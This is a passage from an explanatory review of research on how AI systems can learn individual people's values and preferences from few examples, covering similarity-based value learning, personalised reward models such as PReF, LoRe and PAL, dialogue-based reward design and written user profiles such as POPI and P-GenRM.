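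The annotators and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, a person is asked whether they should pay at a toll booth and replies that they do not have to because they stole the car. All the annotators and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three annotators classed it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classed it as morally wrong. Across all the items about duties and excuses, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), while the leading models' most common reason was "morally wrong" (57%).

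If a model groups this case with thefts and a person groups it with feeble excuses, the model could apply that person's correction to the wrong cases. Machidon and colleagues suggest that such differences may affect how models handle new situations, but they did not test this. The reasons a model gives may also differ from whatever produced its verdict.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared language models' judgements with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models matched people when there was a strong consensus, but failed to capture the range of opinion when people disagreed. They also relied on a narrower set of values than people did. A useful modern version of the ten-value experiment would therefore use acts on which decent people disagree, rather than acts such as stealing from shopkeepers.

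### Whose values did the agents learn?

No agent in the experiment learned an individual's values, because each reward was an average over 20 raters, although Wynn and colleagues present the experiment as a simulation of personalisation. Different people judged similarity and judged the acts, so the data cannot show whether a person's own sense of similarity helps to predict that person's values. All the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, and the researchers acknowledge that these raters' views do not represent everyone's.

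Averaging also makes the task easier by smoothing out each rater's inconsistencies and removing individual differences, which are what a personalised system needs to learn. The results show that agents can learn a local consensus from a small set of acts, which is a necessary step towards learning one person's values but still far from achieving it.

"Few examples" needs a similar qualification. The agents tried only 25 acts, but received 1,000 rewards. Each reward was also precise, with noise that had a standard deviation of one point on a 100-point scale. A single try was enough to learn an act's score almost exactly, so repeats added little. Real owners would tire long before the thousandth question, and they would give much vaguer answers, which might be "don't do that" or a choice between two options.

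There is now some evidence about individuals, but it concerns tastes and impressions, not moral values. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed ten public datasets covering about 20,000 people who had judged faces, artworks, photographs or jokes. The method describes each item with features that are the same for all judges, and each person with four numbers inferred from their judgements. When the population average was used to predict a new person's ratings of facial attractiveness, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.59. Using 20 of that person's own ratings to predict how they would rate other faces raised it to 0.62. For artworks, 20 ratings raised the correlation by 0.09, about three times as much.

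Higashi also looked at how people's preferences differ. With faces, people seemed to agree on which end of each feature was better and to differ only in how much each feature mattered. With art, 28% of raters preferred the opposite side of the abstract-to-figurative scale from the majority. That share was much smaller when different people rated the same works, so it depends on the raters as well as the art.

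This is fairly encouraging for the idea of a shared similarity table. Someone who loves abstract art and someone who hates it may still agree about which paintings are abstract. An agent with the shared table could learn either person's taste from that person's ratings. The table would fail if people's judgements of particular items followed no common features. Higashi used three sets of faces to test a model that allowed for such item-by-item quirks, and the model never improved predictions for new faces.

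But people's similarity judgements differ somewhat. In one dataset, 1,682 people arranged faces on a screen by how alike they seemed. Adjusting the average arrangement to each person raised the correlation with that person's later arrangements from 0.30 to 0.34. Nobody has yet tested whether one person's similarity judgements help an agent learn that person's moral values from a few examples.

### How training on one value spreads inside a language model

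Language models have a rich representation of values before any user corrects them. In a study released in October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested whether that representation predicts how further training generalises.

The researchers started with 211 behaviours from Anthropic's document on Claude and reduced them to 66 values that a single reply could honour or violate, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone. These are dispositions of a chatbot, so they are narrower than most of what people call values. The researchers trained four openly available base models, two sizes from each of two developers, on one value at a time. One training method used 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values, and the other used 5,000 written examples for each of the 66.

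To see what had changed, they tested every model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommended different actions. Another language model scored how well each action followed a given value. If $a$ is a model's average score for a value before training and $a'$ its score afterwards, the effect of training is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

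A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half of the gap to 1, so $G$ is 0.5. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 loses half of the original 0.4, so $G$ is −0.5. On average, training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap for the value it targeted. It also moved other values, usually by less.

The best methods based on the similarity of the models' internal representations predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.45, roughly half the maximum of about 0.89 for methods of this kind. The maximum is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty, for example, may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

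The results were also similar across models. The correlation between models averaged 0.76 for their patterns of side effects and 0.84 for their internal similarities. If this holds more widely, developers could work out how values are related in one model and reuse much of that work for the next.

A second experiment trained one model separately on 64 different sets of six values. The researchers call a set coherent if the model represents its six values as similar to each other. To test how firmly each trained model held to its values, they placed a reply that violated those values in the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user ask to hear more. Models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to return to their values, with a correlation of 0.43. When the researchers measured coherence from written definitions of the values instead, the correlation was 0.12 and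 not significant.

This suggests that some people's values may be harder to instil in a personalised model than others'. A person can sensibly care about both bluntness and gentleness, but if a model represents the two as far apart, training it on both may give a less stable result. This is an extrapolation, since the sets of values were random and did not come from real people. A simpler possible explanation for the correlation is that when six values are similar, the training examples for each also serve the others, so the model in effect gets more practice at the same thing.

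The amount of data is another obstacle to applying the study to individuals. The study used thousands of examples per value, far more than any user will provide, and the effects of training on five examples may not spread in the same way as the effects of training on 4,000.

### Do models arrange values as people do?

Liu and colleagues compared models only with each other. Other researchers have compared models with people, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which places human values on a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone), support each other, while opposite ones, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict.

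The way language models represent values internally only partly matches Schwartz's theory. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found directions inside a language model for ten of Schwartz's values, and their arrangement resembled his broad groups. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) also found that values in the same group tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposites, such as security and self-direction. A correction meant to make such a model more cautious might therefore unexpectedly change how it treats independence.

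In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods of pushing a model towards each of 20 values by altering its internal activity as it runs. With the best method, the similarities between values had a correlation of 0.51 with the distances on Schwartz's circle. Three methods that optimised only for choosing the right answer produced correlations near zero, but promoted the targeted value about as well.

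The difference appeared in the untargeted values. With the methods that followed the circle, promoting one value tended to strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. This is the closest evidence so far that human-like structure in a language model leads to human-like generalisation between values. However, it comes from two models, and similarity to the circle predicted one of the two measures of spread only slightly better than success on the target did. The standard for comparison was also a general theory of values rather than any particular person's judgements.

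Abootorabi and colleagues found that larger models matched the circle more closely, but that the match weakened after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, with the best correlation falling from 0.51 to 0.33. Users correct assistants, not base models, so the models in which a human-like arrangement of values matters most may have lost some of it.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses people's ratings of acts on ten dimensions to directly train how a model represents those acts internally. Two acts count as similar if their ratings are close. Training takes three acts at a time and uses only sets where the ratings clearly show which of two acts is more like the third. It then adjusts the model's internal activity so that the model's own similarities give the same answer. The method uses a Bradley–Terry formula, with similarities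 in place of the usual scores, and needs neither a reward model nor examples of good answers. The paper's conclusion, given in its title, is that safety then generalises.

This again derives similarity from value judgements, as Wynn and colleagues' first simulation did. It is a reasonable way to teach a model a shared morality, because developers can collect the ratings once and use them for everybody. It is much less practical for learning one person's values, because that person would have to rate many acts on ten dimensions before the model had the table, which was meant to save them that work.

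## How can other people's preferences make up for few examples from one person?

Wynn and colleagues' agents used one group's similarity judgements to learn another group's values. Personalised reward models instead learn a set of shared features from many earlier users' choices. They then only have to learn how much a new user cares about each feature.

The standard model writes user u's score for response y to prompt x as

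$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

The features $\phi(x,y)$ are a list of numbers that describe the response and are the same for every user. The weights $w_u$ are a list of the same length, specific to user $u$. The score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, and it goes into the Bradley–Terry model as before.

Suppose a user chooses between a brief, incautious response and a long, cautious one, whose brevity and caution features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the user's weights on these features are (2, −1), the first response scores 2 and the second −1. The difference is 3, so the user picks the first with probability σ(3), about 95%, where σ is the logistic function. A user with the opposite weights, (−2, 1), picks it about 5% of the time. The same two features describe both users' preferences, even though the users usually disagree about such pairs.

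Three teams published this model at about the same time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, call it a reward-feature model in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call it PReF, short for personalisation via reward factorisation, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) call it low-rank reward modelling in *LoRe*. The approach comes from recommendation systems, which fill in a huge table of users and items by assuming that a few underlying patterns explain most of it.

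### Training the features

The three versions follow the same steps:

1. Developers collect preference pairs from many raters and label each pair with an anonymous rater number.
2. They change the last layer of a reward model so that it puts out several numbers, the features, instead of one score. Training fits the features and every rater's weights together.
3. They freeze the features. A newcomer judges a few pairs, and the system fits only that person's weights.

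Sharing features across users greatly reduces what the system must learn from one person. Bose and colleagues started from an existing reward model that represents each response as 4,096 numbers. A separate linear model for each user would need 4,096 weights, but with shared features a handful may be enough. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave PReF 40 answers per user, adding features beyond the sixth brought little improvement.

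The second step is the difficult one, because the features and the weights are both unknown and the model multiplies them together. Training can settle on many different solutions, some of them poor. PReF therefore starts training from a standard decomposition of the table of who chose what, which picks out the strongest patterns in the table. It also penalises large weights. Without either precaution, results varied more from one training run to the next.

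Training must also account for which rater made each choice. Barreto and colleagues tested the alternative by training an ordinary reward model on pooled data and then refitting only its last layer to each new user. The refitted model predicted new users' choices no better than the pooled model did. Features learned from pooled data apparently leave out much of what people disagree about, since representing it does not help a model predict pooled choices.

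The learned features need not match traits that people have names for. A model could replace brevity and caution with their sum and their difference. The user with weights (2, −1) would then have weights (0.5, 1.5), and every score would stay the same, so the data can't show which description is right. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the main directions in their features, and several labels resembled traits they had built into the data, such as formality and conciseness. This is encouraging, but it is still not safe to infer what a user values from a single weight in such a model.

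### More raters or more answers from each?

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the number of raters limits what a model can learn. Suppose $m$ raters each judge $n$ pairs, and a model's loss (its prediction error, scaled from 0 to 1) is measured on their answers. With probability $1-\delta$, the gap between that loss and the loss over the whole population is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18gm\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g=\ln(2/\delta)$$

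Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies, on average, among one rater's answers, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between raters. Collecting more answers from each rater shrinks only the contribution from $V_{\text{within}}$, so bringing the limit down to zero requires more raters.

For example, suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01, the confidence is 95%, and the developers can pay for 10,000 answers. The limit is about 0.043 if 100 raters answer 100 times each, and about 0.006 if 10,000 raters answer once each.

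Individual weights can't be learned from one answer per rater, even though that is optimal under a literal reading of the formula. If everyone answers once, a population split between two opposite tastes looks exactly like one in which everyone is undecided. In practice, studies therefore need many raters and at least several answers from each.

### Fitting a newcomer's weights

Once the features are frozen, each of the newcomer's pairs reduces to a list of feature differences, $d = \phi(x,y_A) - \phi(x,y_B)$, and the probability that the newcomer prefers A is $\sigma(w \cdot d)$. Finding $w$ is then ordinary logistic regression, which takes a fraction of a second and has no local optima worse than the best solution.

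Suppose a new user has judged one pair, and preferred the brief response (1, 0) to the cautious one (0, 1). The further the first weight rises above the second, the more probable this choice becomes, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. PReF avoids this by penalising the sum of the squared weights. Subtracting half that sum from the log-probability of the choice gives best weights of (0.34, −0.34) and a 66% predicted chance that the user would make the same choice again. More answers would let the weights move further from zero.

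With a penalty of this kind, all the weights are zero before the first answer, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and does worse than a pooled model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, writes each user's weights as the population average plus a personal deviation, and penalises the deviation. A new user then starts with the average weights, which change only as the user's answers require. Eldagla and colleagues split the weights in the same way. This seems the better default for small support sets, because the system falls back on what most people like.

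### Choosing which pair to ask about

The newcomer's first answer showed that they value brevity more than caution. It did not show whether they like both, dislike both, or like brevity and dislike caution. Asking about a similar pair would add little new information.

PReF measures this with a matrix that accumulates the information from past answers:

$$H = \beta I + \sum_{s} p_s(1-p_s)\, d_s d_s^{\top}$$

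Here $d_s$ is the feature difference of the $s$-th pair the user has judged, $p_s$ is the predicted probability of choosing its first response, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to $\sqrt{d^{\top} H^{-1} d}$. With $\beta = 1$, as in the example, the square root is 1.18 for the pair the newcomer has already judged and 1.41 for a choice between a response that is both brief and cautious, (1, 1), and one that is neither, (0, 0). PReF would therefore ask about the second pair. A user whose true weights are (2, −1) would pick the brief, cautious response 73% of the time, so the answer is informative but noisy, and the system may need to ask a similar question later.

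PReF finds the combination of features for which its estimate is most uncertain, then steers a language model to write two responses at opposite ends of it, so it does not have to search a fixed list of pairs. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones.

Later work chooses questions by how much their answers would improve predictions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) considers a new user whose preferences on a list of criteria are unknown. One version of its method asks about the criterion where an answer should most reduce uncertainty about all the others. This avoids questions about details of a person's taste that would hardly affect any later prediction.

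### Weights that cannot be negative

Barreto et al. and Shenfeld et al. allow each user's weights on the shared scoring rules to be positive or negative. LoRe requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. This keeps a few odd answers from producing extreme weights, and makes each weight easy to read as that rule's share of the person's taste.

However, this restriction on the weights stops one feature from representing opposite tastes. If brevity is the only feature, no permitted weight can make a brief response score lower than a long one, so the model cannot represent someone who prefers long responses. It needs a second feature, length, that is the reverse of brevity. Weights of (1, 0) then describe someone who prefers brief responses, (0, 1) someone who prefers long ones, and (0.5, 0.5) someone who has no preference.

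Eldagla and colleagues showed this with their 60 artificial users. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, about the same as guessing. Their method, which allows negative weights, reached 89%. With two features, LoRe also reached 89%.

The restriction is less limiting than it looks, because one extra feature is enough in principle to get around it, however many there are already. Suppose the features are brevity, caution and "neither", which is minus the sum of the other two. The user with weights (2, −1) can then have weights (3, 0, 1), since 3 × brevity − (brevity + caution) = 2 × brevity − caution. Dividing these weights by four makes them add up to one, and multiplying the features by four restores the scores. The restriction does harm when there are too few features, which may easily happen if developers do not know how many tastes can be reversed.

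### Prototype users and ideal points

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users. One version represents responses and users as points in the same space. A person likes a response more the closer it is to their ideal point, which is a weighted average of the prototypes' points. In the other version, each prototype turns a prompt into a direction that good responses should follow, and the user's direction is a weighted average of these. In both versions, only the weights have to be fitted for a new user. As in LoRe, they cannot be negative and must add up to one.

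Bose and colleagues point out that the version with directions is a special case of their model, which uses ideal points. An ideal point can also represent a preference for a moderate amount of something. Someone whose ideal length is 200 words will prefer 180 words to either 20 or 800, and no single weight on length can express that. A feature model can express it only if training happens to produce a feature such as "close to 200 words", and a user whose ideal was 400 words would need another feature or a suitable combination of features.

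Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of the Reddit post summaries in which most users always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter. Given ten pairs from each new user, PAL predicted 92% of choices, against 55% for an earlier personalised method that had done well only on users in its training data. The test shows that PAL can place new users correctly, but in about the easiest form of the problem, where there are only two groups and they differ on one obvious feature.

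### Inferring a hidden user variable

An earlier approach, from 2024, trains a neural network, the encoder, to infer a hidden variable that describes a user from that user's preference pairs. A second network takes that variable and a response and outputs a score. The system doesn't need to fit anything for a new user, because the encoder has already learned how to turn pairs into a description. The score can depend on the user in any way the second network can learn, so it need not be a weighted sum.

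In variational preference learning, the encoder outputs a range of plausible values for the hidden variable rather than a single value. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained the encoder to predict the user's other choices while keeping the range close to a standard bell curve unless the preference pairs supported moving it. They also used the width of the range to choose questions. They reported 10% to 25% better results than existing reward models on language datasets with users whose preferences conflicted.

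*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) used a related design called a neural process, which encodes each pair separately and averages the results, so it accepts any number of pairs. The first test used two artificial types of user who disagreed on half of all pairs. No pooled model can exceed 75% accuracy on this test, because it can only guess on that half. The neural process scored 75% with no examples, 88% with three and 97% with ten. The second test used real language-model responses and two simulated users, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. It included only pairs on which these users disagreed, so every choice revealed the user's type, whereas ordinary choices usually reveal much less.

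A characteristic failure of these encoders is that training may leave the hidden variable unused if the scoring network can predict most choices without it. Every user then gets the same scores. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found this failure in variational preference learning by reversing all of a user's choices and checking whether the encoder's output changed. Its remedy is to reverse choices during training too, so that a user and an imaginary user who made the opposite choices receive clearly different descriptions. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same remedy. It also adjusts the encoder's first estimate with 100 steps of fitting to the person's own answers, which brings back some of the individual fitting that encoders were meant to avoid.

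Encoders can also be too simple. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analysed one that averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. They proved that for some new users its predictions stay wrong however many choices it is given. For example, suppose there is only one feature, and the two responses always differ by one unit. The average for a user with weight $w$ then tends to $\tanh(w/2)$, which is 0.46 for a weight of 1 and 0.96 for a weight of 4. A fixed multiplier that recovers the first user's weight gives an estimate of 2.1 for the second user's. The model then predicts an 89% chance of a choice that the second user makes 98% of the time.

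Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough, and add response times, since people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. In their theory, this removes the error. But the limit they proved applies to their encoder, not to choices in general. Logistic regression would recover both weights from the same data, because how consistently somebody chooses shows how strongly they feel.

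The table compares the main variants.

| Method | Shared by all users | Found for a newcomer | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features, PReF | Features | Weights of either sign | Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score |
| LoRe | Features | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Each taste is a blend of shared scoring rules |
| PAL | Prototype users and a map of responses | Non-negative weights that sum to one | Each person is a mixture of the prototypes |
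| Variational preference learning | Encoder and scoring network | A range of values for a hidden variable | Users resemble those the encoder was trained on |
| Neural process | Encoder and scoring network | An average of the encoded pairs | The same |

### Allowing for uncertainty about the user

Most of these methods produce one best estimate of a user's weights. Somebody who has made three consistent choices may get the same weights as somebody who has made nineteen, although there is much less evidence about the first person. Lee and colleagues combine shared features with a range of possible weights for each user. Their encoder produces an estimate and a variance from each pair, and gives estimates with lower variance more influence. The range narrows as the user compares more pairs.

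They also make predictions less confident when the score difference between two responses varies across a user's features. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two features, and response A scores 4 points higher than response B on one and the same on the other. The average difference is 2, which would normally mean an 88% chance of choosing A. The two differences have a variance of 4, so the method divides the average by $\sqrt{1 + \pi \times 4/8}$, or about 1.6, which lowers the predicted chance to 78%.

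On PRISM, Lee and colleagues' method predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model. Calibration improved more noticeably, with the typical gap between the predicted probability of a choice and how often people made it falling from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. This may be more useful in practice than the small gain in accuracy, because a system that can detect when it is uncertain about a user can ask another question or give a more neutral answer.

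In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a range for each weight and use the average to blend several specialised language models into one for the user. In simulations, their 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. However, the simulated users followed the method's own assumptions, so the result confirms that the calculation works but does not show that real people's weights would fall inside the intervals.

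### Results reported by the developers

Barreto and colleagues tested their model on simulated users. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and created users who liked or disliked each one. They trained the model on about 61,000 response pairs, without telling it the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features. They then tested it on 500 new users. With 10 examples from a new user, it predicted about 70% of choices, and most of the possible improvement from adding examples came by 30. It also improved with more raters, as the theory predicts. More varied tastes made the pooled model less accurate but hardly affected a model with at least 32 learned features.

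In a more realistic test, the researchers used existing reward models as stand-ins for users. Each had been trained on real people's preferences, so it represented the average taste of some group. The researchers trained on all but one of these stand-ins, then used 50 examples to adapt to the one left out. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. However, they had kept only examples on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the test measures how much personalisation helps when people disagree but doesn't measure how often they disagree.

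Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on two datasets. In Attributes, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long answers. The second dataset used PRISM's participants and responses. Because those participants rarely judged the same responses, a language model supplied about 50 extra judgements per prompt on their behalf. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF predicted preferences 10% to 15% better than a pooled model. The score was the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen pair in which the user preferred the first response above one in which they preferred the second.

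The researchers then used each reward model to guide a language model's answers, and had another language model judge those answers on the user's behalf. PReF's win rate over unpersonalised answers was about 10% higher than the pooled model's on PRISM and more than 25% higher on Attributes. These are large gains, but a language model playing a person from a description is probably more consistent than the person would be, which makes its preferences easier to learn.

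Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users and on real people's choices from PRISM and the Reddit post summaries. They reported that it outperformed the alternatives, but a data-processing error affected their published accuracies. Independent tests have found much smaller gains, or none, for several of these methods.

Shenfeld and colleagues also ran one small study of personalised answers with real people. Each of 28 volunteers saw 30 prompts and chose between two answers to each. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using features from the simulated Attributes users. For the other 15 prompts, volunteers chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a version adapted to their weights. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). It is impressive that features learned from simulated users transferred to real ones.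 But no volunteer saw answers adapted to somebody else's weights, so some of the gain may have come from changes that most volunteers would have liked.

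## Can an agent learn a person's values from conversation or a written profile?

PReF and similar methods describe a person with a short list of numbers. A user could not tell from looking at the numbers whether they were right or how to correct them. A second family of methods describes a person in text, which may be their explanations, their past choices or a written summary. A language model reads this text whenever it judges or writes a response for that person.

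### A conversation about respect

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a system of this kind, called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, for people with no training in machine learning. Their example is a simple farming game on a six-by-six grid. The grid has four orchards, each belonging to one agent, and agents earn rewards for picking apples but not for collecting garbage. The user teaches the system what it means for one of these agents to behave respectfully:

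1. The user types the value into a chat window, for example by asking for an agent that acts respectfully.
2. The system gathers over 1,000 recordings of agents moving around the grid and sorts them into clusters. It shows the user the most typical recording from each cluster, so that a few examples cover very different behaviour. For each one, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.
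3. A language model guesses which features the user is going by, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests others, such as whether the agent helps to pick up garbage. The user responds, and can go back and explain the first recordings again.
4. The language model judges a second pool of recordings, and the system asks the user about the one it is least sure of. It adds the answer to the conversation and repeats this step until it is sure enough about the rest.
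5. The language model, together with the whole conversation, becomes the reward model. It reads a text version of any new recording and answers 1 (respectful) or 0 (not).

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a later version of the work, defines the uncertainty in step 4 as $1 - |p - q|$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities the model gives to the words "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02.

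### How far people differed about one value

In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo talked to the system for about 16 minutes each and then labelled the same 50 recordings. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Blair and colleagues counted 12 criteria for respect in the conversations. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven criteria each. Some participants thought entering a neighbour's orchard was acceptable if the neighbour had done it first. On average, two participants shared 36% of the criteria that either of them used, and only one pair used exactly the same set.

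In the second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would hurt somebody. They agreed more, with a kappa of 0.46. The table shows how well each method predicted held-out labels. The figures for respect are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
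|---|---|---|
| Dialogue system | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective step | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from that person | 59% | 79% |
| Small neural network, 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

For respect, the dialogue system did best with only four explained recordings per person, and pooling everyone's labels was useless. For the driving dilemmas, with six examples per person, it did much worse than the small networks, which received each dilemma as 26 well-chosen numbers. Conversation therefore seems most useful when people disagree, labels are scarce and nobody knows in advance which features matter.

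The gain from reflection is harder to interpret. Several participants said the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, and everyone labelled the test recordings after the conversation. The comparison model in the second row used only explanations given before the reflective step, so it may have been predicting the labels of people who had since changed their minds.

Blair and colleagues see such changes as a benefit because people often work out their preferences by thinking about them. That is reasonable, but a language model made the suggestions, and the study cannot separate criteria that participants discovered in themselves from those they picked up from the system. The researchers also did not train any agents with these reward models. Training can take millions of steps, and consulting a language model throughout could be very expensive.

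### Putting past choices in the prompt

A simpler method uses choices the person has already made instead of a conversation. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a user's stored preference pairs, followed by a new question and two candidate responses, and the model predicts which response the user would prefer. The model's parameters do not change. Sun and colleagues use a numerical version whose input is a table. Each column holds the feature differences for one past pair and the person's choice, except the last, where the choice is left blank for the model to fill in.

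A new choice takes effect as soon as it enters the prompt, and deleting it removes its influence. But long prompts take more compute, and models do not always use them well. On a selection of PRISM users, adding past choices raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 52% to 56%, well below the 63% of a trained pooled reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes test-time training, which adjusts parameters to fit the user's past choices, then leaves those choices out of the prompt. This makes scoring faster, but the system again stores information about the user as numbers that nobody can interpret.

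When a user's history is too long for the prompt, the system has to select from it. A common approach is retrieval, which turns the new question and all the past ones into lists of numbers, then includes the user's choices on the past questions closest to the new one. Another method, SynthesizeMe, writes a description of the user and selects the past examples that reveal the most about their preferences.

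Retrieval has the same problem that Wynn and colleagues studied, because it depends on how the system measures similarity. Someone's answer to a question about tipping a waiter may reveal a view of fairness that matters for a question about dividing an inheritance, but the two questions have few words in common, and a system that compares topics would miss the connection.

### How much a written summary keeps

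A summary can capture what many choices have in common, but it discards details. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured this loss. One language model read a person's past ratings and wrote a description of the values behind them. Another, trained for the task, predicted the person's other ratings from that description.

The usable information in a description of a person is the amount by which it reduces the error in predicting their new ratings. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information about the person, 0.90 with their past ratings and 0.93 with a summary of those ratings. The summary reduces the error by 0.07 and the ratings reduce it by 0.10, so the summary keeps 70% of the usable information. On four large datasets of political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, summaries by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70%.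 Summaries by two smaller models did not significantly improve predictions on the toxicity data, so a summary's usefulness depends on the model that writes it.

### POPI: training the summary writer

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, train a language model to write more useful summaries. The writer reads a user's signals, such as four or eight preference pairs, and produces several candidate summaries. A second model, the generator, then reads each summary with a new question. A summary earns a high reward if it makes the generator more likely to write the response the user preferred, compared with the one the user rejected. The loss to minimise is

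$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x, z)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x, z)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ the summary, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected responses. $\pi$ is the generator's probability of giving a response when it has the summary, $\pi_0$ is a fixed reference model's probability without it, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the summary raises the logarithm of the chosen response's probability by 10 without changing the rejected response's probability. The bracket then equals 1, which gives the user's actual choice a probability of 73%.

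The generator stays fixed while the writer is trained. Developers can then train the generator to use the summaries, or give the summaries to a different model. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged personalised answers better than ordinary ones when the generator had no extra training.

| Text added to the prompt | Explanations by education level | Film and media reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
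| Raw preference pairs | 49% | 53% | 35% |
| Untrained summary | 47% | 58% | 39% |
| POPI summary | 64% | 81% | 55% |

For the explanations, the average POPI summary was 53 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 3,175 for the raw pairs and 536 for the untrained summary. The training did not penalise length. When the researchers asked the untrained writer for summaries of about 80 tokens, its win rate stayed at 48%, so the gain came from the content of the POPI summaries rather than their length. One POPI summary recommended "child-centric language and simple definitions", and another "technical accuracy and technical jargon".

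The summaries also helped eight models that were not used in training, with average win rates of 71% on explanations and 80% on reviews. On role-play the average was only 53%, and with Claude Sonnet 4 it was 38%, so that model did better without personalisation. The role-play users had complicated personalities, and their eight preference pairs often concerned unrelated topics, so there was probably little to summarise.

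POPI also loses information. On AlignX, a dataset of forum discussions, a generator trained to read users' full signals predicted 74.6% of preferences, compared with 71.1% for one trained to read POPI's summaries. The writer may omit details that the original generator cannot use but a trained one could. In a test with smaller models, the researchers trained the writer and generator in alternation. The summaries became nine times longer, and an ordinary generator that used them won only 17% of comparisons, apparently because they had come to suit only the generator trained with the writer. Keeping one model fixed reduces accuracy somewhat but keeps the summaries useful to other models.

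### P-GenRM: a different set of criteria for each question

POPI writes one summary per user and applies it to every question. But someone may want brief answers while driving and long ones in the evening. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that works out what the user wants each time. The model reads three of the user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants in the present situation, turns that description into weighted criteria and scores each response against them.

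In one example, a user asks for music recommendations, and the model gives 30 points to helpful, specific suggestions and 20 to factual accuracy. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, it gives 25 points to accuracy and nuance and adds 15 for philosophical openness.

The model first learns from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for scoring the preferred response higher, and up to 0.5 for covering preferences that the user has stated or another model has inferred. A last stage adds harder examples. Removing the reward for covering preferences lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the quality of the written reasons is separate from the quality of the verdicts.

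P-GenRM also borrows from other people. It sorts users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences, places a new user in the nearest group and finds the most similar users there. The final score for a response is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} t_j$$

where $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are repeated evaluations based on the user's own history and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are evaluations based on similar users' histories. Since the formula averages each group separately, the similar users always have half the influence, however many there are.

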